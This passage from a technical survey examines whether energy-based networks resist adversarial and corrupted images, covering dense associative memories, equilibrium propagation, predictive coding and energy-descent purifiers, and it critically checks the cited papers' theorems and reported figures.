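The attacker must flip 16.7% of the units when the power n is 2, 20.7% when it is 3 and 24.7% when it is 30. The limit is 25% for both this network and the comparison network. A higher power makes the settled memory harder to attack, but only by bringing it closer to a lookup that needs no settling.

### From features to prototypes

The digit classifier learns its memories through backpropagation, starting from random values. The data set, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 28 × 28 pixels. The network has 784 pixel units, ten label units (one per digit) and 2,000 memories, each of which covers both kinds of unit. To classify an image, the network holds the pixel units fixed at the image's values and starts every label unit at −1. Each label unit then updates once, and the one with the highest value gives the answer.

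The update compares the energy with a label on and with it off. For a single memory, the difference is roughly its weight for that label times its match with the image raised to the power n − 1. Negative matches count as zero in this version. The update is therefore a feedforward network with one hidden layer, with memories as hidden units and the power n − 1 as the activation function. At n = 2 the activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU was the usual choice in deep networks in 2016.

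The power n determines how many memories contribute to an answer. Suppose one memory matches an image best and another matches it 90% as well. At n = 2 the second memory contributes 90% as much as the best, and at n = 30 about 5% as much. A low-power network can therefore assemble a digit from many partial matches, and its memories become features, fragments useful for several digits. In a high-power network, one memory contributes nearly all of the answer, so it has to contain nearly all of a digit. Krotov and Hopfield call such memories prototypes.

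"Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition" shows 25 randomly chosen memories from each of several networks as images. At n = 2 and n = 3 the memories did not look like digits, while at n = 20 and n = 30 most had each specialised in a single digit. These prototypes are blurred constructions, not copies of training images.

These weights are unusually readable, partly because each memory connects directly to the pixels and can be drawn as an image. In a deeper network, a memory would be a list of hidden-unit activities. Here, a person can look through the 2,000 memories, find one with the wrong label, and see which memory determined how a given test image was classified. The evidence is a few dozen pictures, with no measurement of how well people can use them.

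The network computes in one pass, so settling does not contribute to this readability. Prototypes also don't require a high power. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) found in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* that an ordinary Hopfield network given many similar patterns can lose the individual patterns and form a single strong attractor that represents the group.

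### The 2017 experiments

In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) trained four of these classifiers, with powers 2, 3, 20 and 30. The classifiers' error rates on clean test images were 1.51%, 1.44%, 1.61% and 1.80%, close to the 1.6% that ordinary networks had reached with backpropagation alone. The high-power networks therefore lost very little accuracy.

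One experiment started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to increase a network's confidence in a chosen digit. Networks with a low power n produced speckle that no person would call a digit. Those with n = 20 and n = 30 produced plausible handwritten digits, even though they had not been trained to generate anything.

They then tested all four networks on 1,000 such images from each network. The n = 2 network classified its own speckled images as digits with 98.5% average confidence, and the n = 3 network was also very confident about them. The n = 20 and n = 30 networks had about 10% confidence, which is chance level for ten digits. All four networks classified the digits generated by the n = 30 network with high confidence.

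The adversarial images were made by moving a test image towards the network's second choice of label until its top two labels were exactly tied. At n = 2 and n = 3, the tied image looked like the original with a little speckle. At n = 30, it looked like two digits morphed together, or like the original with a faint second digit on top.

They repeated this for all 10,000 test images and all four networks, stopping one step past the tie so that each image just fooled the network it was made for. They then tested every network on every set of altered images. Images made to fool the n = 2 network also fooled the n = 3 network, and vice versa, but the n = 30 network classified about 97% of both sets correctly. Images made to fool the n = 30 network also fooled the low-power networks.

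### What the 97% supports

The n = 30 network misclassifies about 3% of these images, against 1.8% of clean ones, which is low for a network with no adversarial training. This does not measure robust accuracy, because nobody attacked the n = 30 network within a fixed perturbation limit. The images were made without any knowledge of that network. They lie one step past another network's border, and most are nearly clean digits, so the n = 30 network can classify them correctly if its own border is somewhere else. The experiment does show that low-power networks have borders in similar places and high-power networks do not.

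When the attack targets the n = 30 network, it works about 99% of the time, as the construction guarantees. In the other 1% or so, the network had misclassified the original image and the attack moved it to the right answer. Krotov and Hopfield argue that the altered images are ambiguous, so a person would hesitate too. Their printed examples support this, but they did not test human viewers or report perturbation sizes. The average distance from a test image to the border, for each power, would have been the most useful number in the paper.

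Even that distance would depend on the search method, which follows the gradient until it reaches a border that need not be the nearest one. A speckled image much closer to the original might also fool the n = 30 network. One would want to see PGD fail to find such an image before calling the network robust.

The comparison with deep learning is also indirect. The n = 2 network represents ReLU networks because it has the same form as a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. Krotov and Hopfield also tried higher powers as activation functions in ordinary deep networks. These networks resisted attacks better than ReLU networks but worse than Krotov and Hopfield's own classifier. They attributed the difference to other parts of the training method but didn't identify which. So the activation function accounts for some of the effect, and something in the training accounts for more. Attractors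 account for none of it, since all four networks are feedforward when they classify.

Krotov and Hopfield suggested using a high-power network as a guard that rejects any image it cannot classify confidently before the image reaches a more accurate network. This should stop an attacker who doesn't know about the guard. An attacker who knows about it can make images against the n = 30 network, and in Krotov and Hopfield's table the low-power networks misclassify those images too.

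### Why prototypes may be harder to attack

Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, develops a theory of how features and prototypes differ, and the theory involves settling. A "teacher" network holds one hidden pattern and produces noisy examples of it. A "student" network stores the examples as its memories. The goal is for it to settle on the hidden pattern, which it was never given.

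If the noise is low, each example resembles the hidden pattern and acts as a prototype. If the noise is high, each example looks unrelated to the hidden pattern, and the examples act as features that lead to it only through their combined pull.

The attack starts the student at the hidden pattern and overwrites a fraction ε of its units with the values of one stored example. In the feature regime, the examples together pull towards the hidden pattern with a strength proportional to s(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, where s grows with the number of examples and with their quality. The copied example pulls with εⁿ⁻¹. The student recovers as long as the first pull is stronger, so the largest attack it tolerates is

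ε* = s^(1/(n−1)) / (1 + s^(1/(n−1)))

For n = 4, this gives ε = ⅓ at s = ⅛, ½ at s = 1 and ⅔ at s = 8. About half of the copied values already agree with the hidden pattern, so ε = ½ flips only a quarter of the units. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because they don't resemble any stored example.

In the prototype regime the same attack is harmless, because a student that converges to the copied example ends up close to the hidden pattern, which is the right answer. Thériault uses this to explain why the high-power digit classifiers resisted attack.

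Images that fool those classifiers still exist. The theory doesn't rule them out because it has only one hidden pattern, while a digit classifier has ten classes. An attacker can push a 3 towards a prototype of an 8, and the result would look like the faint double digits of 2017. The theory also covers only attacks that copy a single example, and its student settles from a starting state, whereas the classifier holds its pixels fixed and updates once. Thériault offers the student as a toy model of the classifier, and it explains why features are fragile better than it explains how robust prototypes are.

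### A bound on corrupted bits

Gaikwad set out to prove how much deliberate damage a dense memory of finite size can repair. In each round an adversary flips a fraction ρ of the units, and the network then makes one sweep, which is N single-unit updates. The theorem assumes that the other patterns interfere only weakly in any state close enough to the target. It defines a recovery rate

c = 1/n − 2(n − 1)P/Nⁿ⁻¹

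and states that recall succeeds if ρ < c/2. Take 500 units, 1,250 patterns and n = 3. Then P/N² is 0.005, c is 0.313, and the network should survive ρ up to 0.157, or 78 flipped units in every sweep.

In the experiments, the network started with 20% of its units wrong and went through ten rounds of attack. The measured threshold is the ρ at which half of 80 runs still succeeded.

| Units | Patterns | Theorem | Formula in the appendix | Measured threshold |
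|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 0.157 | 0.285 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.147 | 0.270 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.157 | 0.285 | 0.18 |

The theorem's guarantee should be below every measured threshold, but in the second and third rows it is not. Even in the first row, 16% of the runs against the stronger adversary failed at ρ = 0.15, which is within the guaranteed bound.

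The appendix states the theorem's bound as a different formula, ½(γ − n(n − 1)P/Nⁿ⁻¹), where γ is the starting overlap, here 0.6. This formula gives values that are nearly twice as large and exceed all four measurements. Gaikwad also calculates a version from the measured overlaps between patterns. Its values, 0.064 to 0.132, stay below the measurements, but Gaikwad offers it as a refinement suggested by the proof, not as a theorem.

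The proof sketch has a problem of its own. It bounds the number of wrong units W from one sweep to the next by

W ← (1 − c)W + ρN

This levels off at ρN/c. With ρ at the theorem's limit of c/2, that level is N/2, and a state with half its units wrong contains no information about the pattern. The recurrence therefore limits the damage during the attack but does not show that the network reaches its target.

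The appendix derives a usable intermediate condition. For the state to stay close enough to the target after each attack, ρ must be below c(1 − γ)/2. The theorem then drops the factor (1 − γ). If the factor is kept, the bound in the first row is 0.063, or 31 units per sweep, and all four measured thresholds are well above their bounds.

This smaller bound still needs the assumption of weak interference. Gaikwad argues that random patterns satisfy this assumption, but the argument treats the network's state as unrelated to the patterns it is not recalling. An adversary who knows those patterns can choose flips that move the state towards one of them. Both adversaries in the experiments instead looked for units with weak support, and their thresholds were identical.

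Correlated patterns are much harder to recall. With 2,500 random patterns in 500 units, the cubic network recovered from 20% corruption in every trial. It never recovered when Gaikwad gave a third of the patterns some values copied from the first one. Photographs were similarly hard to recall. With 100 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images stored, about half the trials succeeded whether corruption was 10% or 30%, because many of the stored images were not stable states.

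On MNIST, by contrast, the network succeeded every time, even with 1,000 stored digits and 45% corruption. But the conversion to black and white had left typical pairs of digits agreeing on about 99.9% of their pixels, and a trial counted as a success when 95% of the pixels were right. Returning the wrong digit would therefore usually have counted as a success.

### A spurious attractor at zero overlap

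High powers have another cost when the units are noisy. Rooke, Krotov and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory*, studied dense memories at nonzero temperature, storing far fewer patterns than they could hold. When the state overlaps with only one pattern, the overlap m changes at the rate

dm/dt = −m + tanh(n mⁿ⁻¹/T)

If n is above 2, mⁿ⁻¹ is much smaller than m near m = 0, so the first term dominates and the overlap shrinks to zero. At any temperature above zero, there is therefore an extra attractor where the units flip at random and the state matches no pattern. Hopfield networks have no such attractor at temperatures low enough for them to recall any pattern.

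Solving the equation at T = 1 shows the trade-off:

| Power n | Starting corruption it can repair | Units wrong after settling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | anything below 50% | 2.1% |
| 3 | up to about 33% | 0.3% |
| 4 | up to about 24% | 0.03% |

A higher power gives a cleaner memory but a smaller basin. Cooling the network shrinks the extra attractor, which disappears at T = 0. But in a physical device, a cooler network dissipates more energy relative to the temperature. Rooke and colleagues found that driving networks with higher powers from one memory to the next also took more work. The 2017 classifier avoids the problem because it has no noise and makes only one update.

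### One update of attention

Powers are not the only way to sharpen an energy. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer and colleagues used exponentials, and states made of real numbers instead of ±1. For stored patterns xₖ and a state q, the energy is, up to a constant,

E(q) = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) log Σₖ exp(β xₖ·q)

and the update that lowers it is

q ← Σₖ pₖ xₖ, with pₖ = exp(β xₖ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·q)

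The network scores how well q matches each pattern, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and replaces q with the weighted average of the patterns. A large β puts almost all the weight on the best match, much as a large n does. The capacity of such networks can grow exponentially with pattern length.

The same calculation appears in transformers, the networks behind large language models. An attention layer compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, converts the matches to weights in the same way, and returns a weighted average of value vectors. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) explains that one update is exactly one attention step if the query is q, the stored patterns serve as both keys and values, and β is 1/√D for vectors of length D. Real transformers first multiply the queries, keys and values by learned matrices. *Flipped Classroom*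 (2024), a paper on image recognition, describes that version, in which the Hopfield update produces the average and a further matrix converts it into the layer's output.

Attention is equivalent to a single step of the memory network's update. A transformer layer does not repeat that step until the state stops changing, and the next layer has different matrices and keys. In a memory network, the patterns are fixed and a damaged cue sets the starting state. But when a transformer attends to its own input, the text supplies both the query and the patterns, so an attacker who edits the text can change the energy landscape as well as the starting state.

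Settling may not help. If a network stores 1,000 random patterns of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and starts exactly at one of them with β = 1/√64 = 0.125, the first update gives that pattern a weight of about 64%, and the other 999 share the rest. The second update gives it only about 17%, and further updates blend all the patterns together. A larger β would keep the state close to the correct pattern, and a transformer can get the same effect by learning larger query and key matrices. Even then, the weights from this formula never reach exactly zero, so every other pattern still contributes slightly. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes variants that retrieve a stored pattern exactly and still have exponential capacity.

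## Image classifiers trained by equilibrium propagation and predictive coding

The 2017 digit classifiers updated their labels only once, so they provide no evidence on whether settling makes a classifier robust. Equilibrium propagation trains classifiers that settle both during training and at test time. Predictive coding, a related method from neuroscience, also uses settling during training. At test time, however, a standard predictive coding network computes exactly what a feedforward network with the same weights would.

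### Learning from two settled states

Scellier and Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. Their networks have layers, like a feedforward network, but every connection works in both directions with the same weight. Layer n follows the update

sⁿ ← σ(Wₙsⁿ⁻¹ + Wₙ₊₁ᵀsⁿ⁺¹)

where sⁿ is the layer's state, Wₙ holds the weights between layers n − 1 and n, and σ keeps the activity within fixed limits. The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, so that the same weights also carry signals downwards. Layer 0 is the image, which stays clamped.

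Training on one labelled image takes three steps:

1. In the free phase, the network settles with the image clamped and no information about the label.
2. In the nudged phase, the energy E gains an extra term βC. The cost C measures how far the output is from the correct label, and β is a small number. The network settles again, into a state whose output is slightly closer to the label.
3. Each weight then changes in proportion to (s′ᵢs′ⱼ − sᵢsⱼ)/β, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the free states of the two units it connects and the primes mark their nudged states.

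The third step needs only the activity of the two connected units, whereas backpropagation has to send error signals back through the whole network. This appeals to hardware engineers because a physical circuit could settle by itself and then adjust each connection locally.

It may seem surprising that such a local rule follows the gradient of the cost. A settled state is a flat point of the total energy F = E + βC, so small shifts in the units do not change F to first order. If θ stands for the weights, the settled value of F therefore changes at the rate ∂F/∂θ as the weights change, and at the rate C as β changes. Differentiating in either order gives the same result, so at β = 0

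dC/dθ = d/dβ (∂F/∂θ)

The left side is the gradient that training needs. The right side is the difference between two nearby settled states, divided by β.

A single unit with the energy ½z² − wxz, which settles at z = wx, shows how closely equilibrium propagation approximates the gradient. With w = 0.5, x = 1, a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the free state is 0.5. A nudge of β = 0.1 moves it to 0.545, which gives a weight change of 0.455, compared with 0.5 from the exact gradient. The centred version, which compares a nudge towards the target with an equal nudge away from it, gives 0.505. Laborieux and colleagues introduced this version in 2021, and it made training on CIFAR-10 practical.

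Vinayak E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, point out that the gradient from equilibrium propagation closely matches the one backpropagation would compute through the same network's settling steps. The learning rule itself is therefore unlikely to make these classifiers robust. If they resist attacks, the more likely cause is their feedback connections or some other feature of their design.

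### The Los Alamos comparison

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory expected networks trained by equilibrium propagation to be robust because of their feedback. In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024), they trained networks with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and a final readout layer that took no part in the settling. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and trained each network from five random seeds.

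They compared these networks with a standard convolutional neural network (CNN) of the same depth trained by backpropagation, adversarially trained versions of that CNN, and a seven-layer vision transformer. They used four attacks, which were PGD, AutoAttack, the Square attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Square attack is a black-box random search, and they ran it on 600 images. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network err.

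The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. For PGD, ε is the maximum Euclidean length of the whole change to the image, and for the Square attack it is the maximum change to each pixel value.

| Network | Clean images | Mean over all attacks and strengths | PGD, ε = 0.31 | PGD, ε = 1.00 | Square, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CNN | 88 | 43 | 31 | 11 | 13 |
| Vision transformer | 85 | 51 | 48 | 19 | 15 |
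| Equilibrium propagation | 88 | 58 | 63 | 15 | 47 |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 0.5 | 82 | 60 | 79 | 35 | 50 |
| Adversarially trained, ε = 1.0 | 74 | 61 | 76 | 52 | 55 |

Equilibrium propagation almost matches adversarial training in mean accuracy under attack and loses no clean accuracy, but this result comes mostly from weak attacks. At a PGD length of 0.31, the equilibrium propagation network is right twice as often as the standard CNN. At 1.00, it is only four points ahead of the standard CNN and falls behind the vision transformer, while the adversarially trained networks still reach 35% and 52% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255 is 6%, compared with 7% for the standard CNN and 17% and 26% for the adversarially trained networks. Its decision boundaries seem to lie farther from the images than those of an ordinary CNN, but not far enough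 to withstand white-box attacks of the usual size.

The mean also includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no limit on perturbation size. Its strength setting, c, controls how much weight is given to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small. At a high setting, a well-run attack should fool a network on nearly every image. Yet at c = 1, the highest setting tested, the equilibrium propagation network still classified 29% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with about 2% for the standard CNN. This suggests that the attack stopped searching too early, rather than that no change to those images could fool the network. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer had the best score at every setting.

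Differences of a few points between networks are weak evidence that one is more robust, because the published numbers have several inconsistencies. The published means do not match the tables in the appendix. Averaging the 16 attacked accuracies there gives 26% for the standard CNN, 37% for the transformer, 49% for equilibrium propagation, and 50% and 53% for the two adversarially trained networks. These averages are lower than the published means but rank the networks in the same order. The CIFAR-10 AutoAttack results for equilibrium propagation are also identical to its PGD results, to the last digit, at all four strengths. This is probably a copying error, since the two attacks limit changes to the image in different ways, and at the strongest setting AutoAttack could make changes 1.7 times as long. Finally, the adversarially trained networks are more accurate under the weakest PGD attack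 (85% and 79%) than on clean images (82% and 74%), although an attack should lower accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 images with natural corruptions, networks trained by equilibrium propagation did better than all the others on every type of corruption except changes in contrast, and adversarially trained networks did badly. Creating these corruptions doesn't involve gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the advantage.

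### Did masked gradients help?

Mansingh and colleagues checked in two ways whether gradients might vanish when the network is close to equilibrium. They compared PGD with AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack, and found similar accuracy under both. They also ran PGD through different numbers of settling steps. The attack became stronger as the network settled for longer, levelling off after 60 to 70 steps, whereas vanishing gradients should have weakened it.

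The tables add some evidence that the gradients are useful. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the Square attack alone leaves 24% accuracy and AutoAttack leaves 6%. AutoAttack includes the Square attack, so its gradient-based parts must have found most of the damaging changes, which they could hardly have done with useless gradients.

These checks make vanishing gradients unlikely. They are weaker evidence against the other problem from Section 1, misleading gradients near the border of a basin. PGD ran for only 20 steps, and an attack designed around the settling process might do better.

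Mansingh and colleagues explain the robustness with the basin argument from Section 1. Here, however, the image is clamped, so changing it moves the steady state itself. They propose that the probability of reaching the same state is proportional to εᵅ, where ε is the size of the change and α is a positive "uncertainty exponent". This would make reaching the same state less likely as the change gets smaller, so they presumably meant the probability of reaching a different state. They left measuring the exponent to future work.

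Other differences between the networks could account for the results. The standard CNN normalised activity after every convolutional layer, and the settling network's energy function has no such step. Weight size may also matter, because small weights tend to magnify a change in the input less, whether or not the network settles. Vinayak E P and Srinivasan found that equilibrium propagation produced much smaller weights in a deeper network of the same family than backpropagation did in the feedforward equivalent, with many close to zero in the later layers.

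### Copying the settled states into a feedforward network

A year later, in *Distilled Feedforward Networks Are As Robust as Energy-Based Models* (Mansingh, Kenyon and Teti, 2025), members of the same group trained ordinary feedforward networks, which do not settle, to reproduce the fixed points of the settling networks. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The students were about as robust as their teachers against white-box attacks, black-box attacks and natural corruptions on both CIFAR collections, and they took far less time per image.

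This experiment is the most informative in the section on whether settling at run time makes a classifier robust. Its result also makes mathematical sense. If settling always begins from the same state, each image leads to one final state, so the final state is a function of the image, and a feedforward network can approximate that function. Whether a small change to an image alters the answer depends on the function, however the computer evaluates it. The settling network may have needed its loop to learn a fairly robust function, but another network can approximate that function without the loop.

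The result also reduces the concern about gradient masking. A student has no settling loop in which gradients could fade or mislead, but it was still about as robust as its teacher under white-box attacks. If the teacher had only seemed robust because its loop kept attacks from finding damaging perturbations, its student should have done much worse.

The experiment does not show where the robustness originally came from. The teachers settled throughout their training, so settling may still help a network learn a function that other training misses. Alternatively, the student may benefit from learning detailed target states instead of bare labels, whatever network supplies them. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* reports that students can inherit much of a teacher's robustness even when trained only on clean images, so inheriting robustness does not require an energy-based teacher. Distilling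 a standard CNN of the same size in the same way could separate the two explanations. If its students were also more robust than usual, distillation would explain the robustness.

The idea of replacing the settling network predates the question of robustness. *Initialized Equilibrium Propagation for Backprop Free Training* (2019) trained a fast feedforward network to predict the fixed points because settling was too slow for large networks. The 2025 group proposes distillation as an alternative to adversarial training. That may suit someone who cares about natural corruption and clean accuracy, but a student that only matches its teacher would still be much less robust than an adversarially trained network to white-box attacks at the usual perturbation limits.

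### Predictive coding and the forward pass

Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain, in which each area predicts the activity of a neighbouring one and uses the errors to correct itself. In the version that machine learning researchers usually train, each layer predicts the layer above it. If hₖ is the activity of layer k and fₖ(hₖ₋₁) is the value that a feedforward network would compute for it, the energy is

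E = ½ Σₖ ‖εₖ‖², with εₖ = hₖ − fₖ(hₖ₋₁)

where εₖ is the prediction error of layer k. Cardoni and Leroux (2025), in *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation*, describe the usual training procedure. One clamps the image at the bottom and the correct label at the top. The hidden layers then move downhill in energy:

dhₖ/dt = −εₖ + Jₖ₊₁ᵀεₖ₊₁

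Here Jₖ₊₁ is the matrix of partial derivatives of fₖ₊₁. The first term pulls the layer towards the prediction from the layer below, and the second adjusts the layer to improve its own prediction of the next layer. Once the hidden layers have settled, each weight changes by an amount that depends on the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other.

In a predictive coding network with two connections in a chain, each with weight 1, a forward pass from an input of 1 gives 1 for both the hidden unit and the output. If the output is then clamped at a target of 2, the hidden unit settles at 1.5 and both errors equal 0.5. The two weights change in proportion to 0.5 and 0.75, whereas backpropagation would change both in proportion to 1. The difference disappears in the limit of a weak nudge toward the target, as used in equilibrium propagation. With a nudge of strength β, each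 error divided by β is 1/(1 + 2β), which approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

At test time the label is unknown, so the output is free to move. At a fixed point, the top layer's error must be zero because there is no layer above it. The second term then vanishes for the layer below, so that layer's error must also be zero, and so on down to the first layer. The only fixed point is therefore h₁ = f₁(x), h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on, which is exactly the forward pass. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) uses this equivalence to replace the whole free phase with a single forward pass.

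This network meets every condition of the basin argument. It has an energy function and a single attractor for each image, and its hidden units return to that attractor if disturbed. But an adversarial image that fools a feedforward network with the same weights also fools this one, because the clamped image determines where the attractor lies. The energy can't be used to detect adversarial images either, since it falls to zero for both clean and adversarial images. Predictive coding can make such a classifier more robust only by finding better weights during training.

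### Feedback that does change the answer

The equivalence fails if a network has extra feedback that is still active at test time. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added such feedback to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two classifiers already trained on ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes). They left the classifiers' forward weights unchanged and trained new downward connections to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above.

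The network begins with a forward pass and then updates its layers repeatedly. With the default settings, a layer's new state is 0.8 times its forward input, plus 0.1 times the reconstruction from above, plus 0.1 times its old state, minus a small correction that improves its reconstruction of the layer below. Before the first update, each network gives the same answers as the original classifier, so any later change must come from the iterations. The comparison is cleaner than most in this field because each network has the same forward weights and training as its original classifier.

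Under random noise, accuracy rose over successive steps, while accuracy on clean images fell slightly. The reconstructed images and the activity in every layer also moved closer to their clean versions, even though the feedback connections had only learned to reconstruct clean images. One can inspect the reconstructions after each step to see what the network has kept of the image, which the energy of a standard predictive coding network does not show.

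The gains were less general on a benchmark with 19 types of corruption. With the default settings, the iterations helped against several kinds of added noise but did not improve the overall score. The score improved only after Choksi and colleagues tuned the balance between forward input, feedback and memory. ResNets, another family of image classifiers, were harder to tune. The method could make them robust to each type of noise with settings chosen for that type, but it was difficult to find one set that worked for all types. A deployed network would need such a set because the corruption it will meet is not known in advance.

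To test adversarial robustness, they chose 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly at every step. They ran only targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label and so are harder than attacks that can produce any wrong label. On average the attacks succeeded less often after more iterations, though this trend reversed at some perturbation sizes. A black-box attack on EfficientNetB0 also succeeded less often, but they tried it on only 100 images. They say the networks still fall far short of the best defences, and suggest adding adversarial training.

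Choksi and colleagues show in an appendix that a weak baseline explains the apparent benefit of a 2018 predictive coding network by Wen and colleagues. The network had seemed about ten percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than its feedforward version. Retuning the feedforward version raised its accuracy from about 60% to 70%, and extra normalisation layers raised it to 72%, level with the recurrent network. The recurrent network also performed at chance in its early steps, and its total reconstruction error grew over time, so it was not gradually refining its answer as a predictive coding network should.

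### A theorem about weights

Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, argue that predictive coding networks are more robust than networks trained by backpropagation. They claim that the guarantee covers disturbances to the input, the weights and the starting state. Their robustness theorem, however, is about this quantity:

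‖W(t) − W*‖ ≤ Ce^(−λt)‖ΔW‖ + O(ε)

W* is the set of trained weights, ΔW is a small disturbance to them, ε is the size of that disturbance, and t is training time. C and λ are positive constants. The theorem describes how the weights return to W* if someone disturbs them and training continues, and it has no term for the input image.

The theorem concerns the stability of training, so it doesn't imply robustness to adversarial images, which depends on the final weights. A standard predictive coding network computes the same function at test time as a feedforward network with the same weights. If both training methods arrived at W*, the two networks would have exactly the same adversarial images, however stable the training was.

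Even for weights, the conditions do not guarantee the exponential return that Mali and colleagues describe. Their objective is the sum of the ordinary loss and the remaining prediction error. Suppose that there is a single weight w and that both parts equal w⁴. This satisfies all the conditions of the theorem near w = 0, and training follows

dw/dt = −8w³

Starting from 0.1, the weight takes 18.75 units of time to fall to 0.05 and another 75 to fall to 0.025. Under exponential decay, each halving would take the same time. The bound still holds because its O(ε) term allows the weights to stay away from W* by an amount comparable to the original disturbance. The bound therefore guarantees little more than that the weights will not drift far.

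The paper's experiments measure learning speed and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, predictive coding needed 61 to 65 passes through the training data to reach its best validation accuracy, and backpropagation needed 70 to 74. Final accuracy was about 88% for both. These results are evidence that predictive coding can learn in fewer passes, but they don't show whether it resists perturbed images.

### Training cost and depth

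Both methods have to let a network settle before every weight update, which takes a lot of computation on ordinary computers. In 2020 Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley estimated that predictive coding takes roughly 100 times as much computation as backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues cite a 2025 reformulation of predictive coding by Goemaere and colleagues that adjusts the errors instead of the activities and speeds up the simulation more than a hundredfold.

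Cardoni and Leroux measured shorter training times with predictive coding than with backpropagation on a five-layer network, at 4.3 seconds versus 9.5 seconds for each pass through CIFAR-10. On a small fully connected network, predictive coding was 56% slower. Part of the speed-up may come from the software, because the two methods ran in different libraries and the backpropagation times look odd, with a nine-layer network finishing sooner than a seven-layer one. When they trained from scratch, predictive coding also gave lower accuracy than backpropagation, and it did worse as the networks got deeper.

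Depth was the main obstacle for both methods until recently. The error signal weakens as it moves down from the output layer and can eventually be lost in rounding errors. Kerjan and colleagues got much further by training a predictive coding network with the centred version of equilibrium propagation. In their five-layer tests, the nudged phase needed only about as many updates as the network had layers, enough for the signal to travel from top to bottom.

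Their ten-layer network is the first trained by either method on full-size ImageNet. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 13.23% of test images, against 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Its single best guess was wrong for 33.81% of images, against 32.35% with backpropagation. A faster version uses one nudged state instead of two and chooses the sign of the nudge at random. It takes roughly half as long to train and had a top-five error of 14.02%.

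The choice between nudging and clamping mattered more on harder data. The two did about equally well on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, nudging with cross-entropy, the usual cost function for classification, was clearly better in all but one of the versions tested. Clamping cannot use cross-entropy because it fixes the output directly, which leaves no cost function to choose.

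Networks that settle at test time have not reached this scale. Vinayak E P and Srinivasan trained a network with 13 sets of weights, which made almost no progress in training without skip connections that let signals bypass some layers. The version with skip connections reached 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 93.78% of its feedforward equivalent trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-100 it reached 71.05%, about four points below the feedforward network's 75.12%.

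Each training step used 120 free updates and two nudged phases of 50 updates each, and the whole run took more than 30 hours on one graphics processor. Vinayak E P and Srinivasan fixed the number of updates in advance and did not wait for the state to stop changing. Their networks may therefore have learned from states that were only close to equilibrium, where the mathematics of equilibrium propagation holds only approximately.

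In 2024, Nest and Ernoult proposed a hybrid network in which some blocks settle and others are feedforward. They intended the settling blocks to run on analogue circuits, which would settle physically and avoid the slow simulation. The hybrid reached 46% accuracy on the 32 × 32 version of ImageNet. The full-size ImageNet result came from a network that classifies each image in one forward pass, so it shows that equilibrium propagation can train large classifiers but does not test whether they benefit from settling.

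## Cleaning corrupted images by energy descent

The classifiers in Section 4 kept the image clamped, so changing the image moved the attractor. An adversarial purifier instead uses the image as a starting state. It changes the pixels step by step to reduce an energy function that is low for natural photographs, then passes the cleaned image to an ordinary feedforward classifier. In principle, this removes the attack as it would any other error in the starting state. Researchers first reported robust accuracies of 55% and 71% on CIFAR-10 for two such purifiers, without retraining the classifier. By 2026, better attacks had lowered these figures to about 6% and 42%.

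### Descent with noise

The energy U(x) comes from a neural network that takes an image x and returns a single number. Training lowers this number for real photographs and raises it for images that the network's own descent produces. To clean an image, the purifier repeats the Langevin update

x ← x − (τ²/2)∇U(x) + τz

where τ sets the step size and z is fresh random noise in every pixel. The gradient moves the image downhill while the noise keeps shaking it, so it never comes fully to rest. After enough steps, the chance of finding any particular image is proportional to exp(−U(x)), whatever the starting image was. That would erase every attack, but it would erase the content too, and a photograph of a cat could end up as a ship.

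Purification therefore has to stop after the perturbation has faded and before the image changes class. The time available depends on the energy landscape. For example, a single number x with energy U(x) = B(x² − 1)² has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge of height B between them. By a standard approximation, crossing the ridge takes on average about 8.9eᴮ times as long as a starting error takes to fade within a valley. This factor is about 1,300 at B = 5 and nearly 200,000 at B = 10. High ridges between classes leave plenty of time for cleaning, but they don't help if the attacker has already pushed the image across the ridge, or so close to it that many of the random paths cross.

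### Filling in and recalling images

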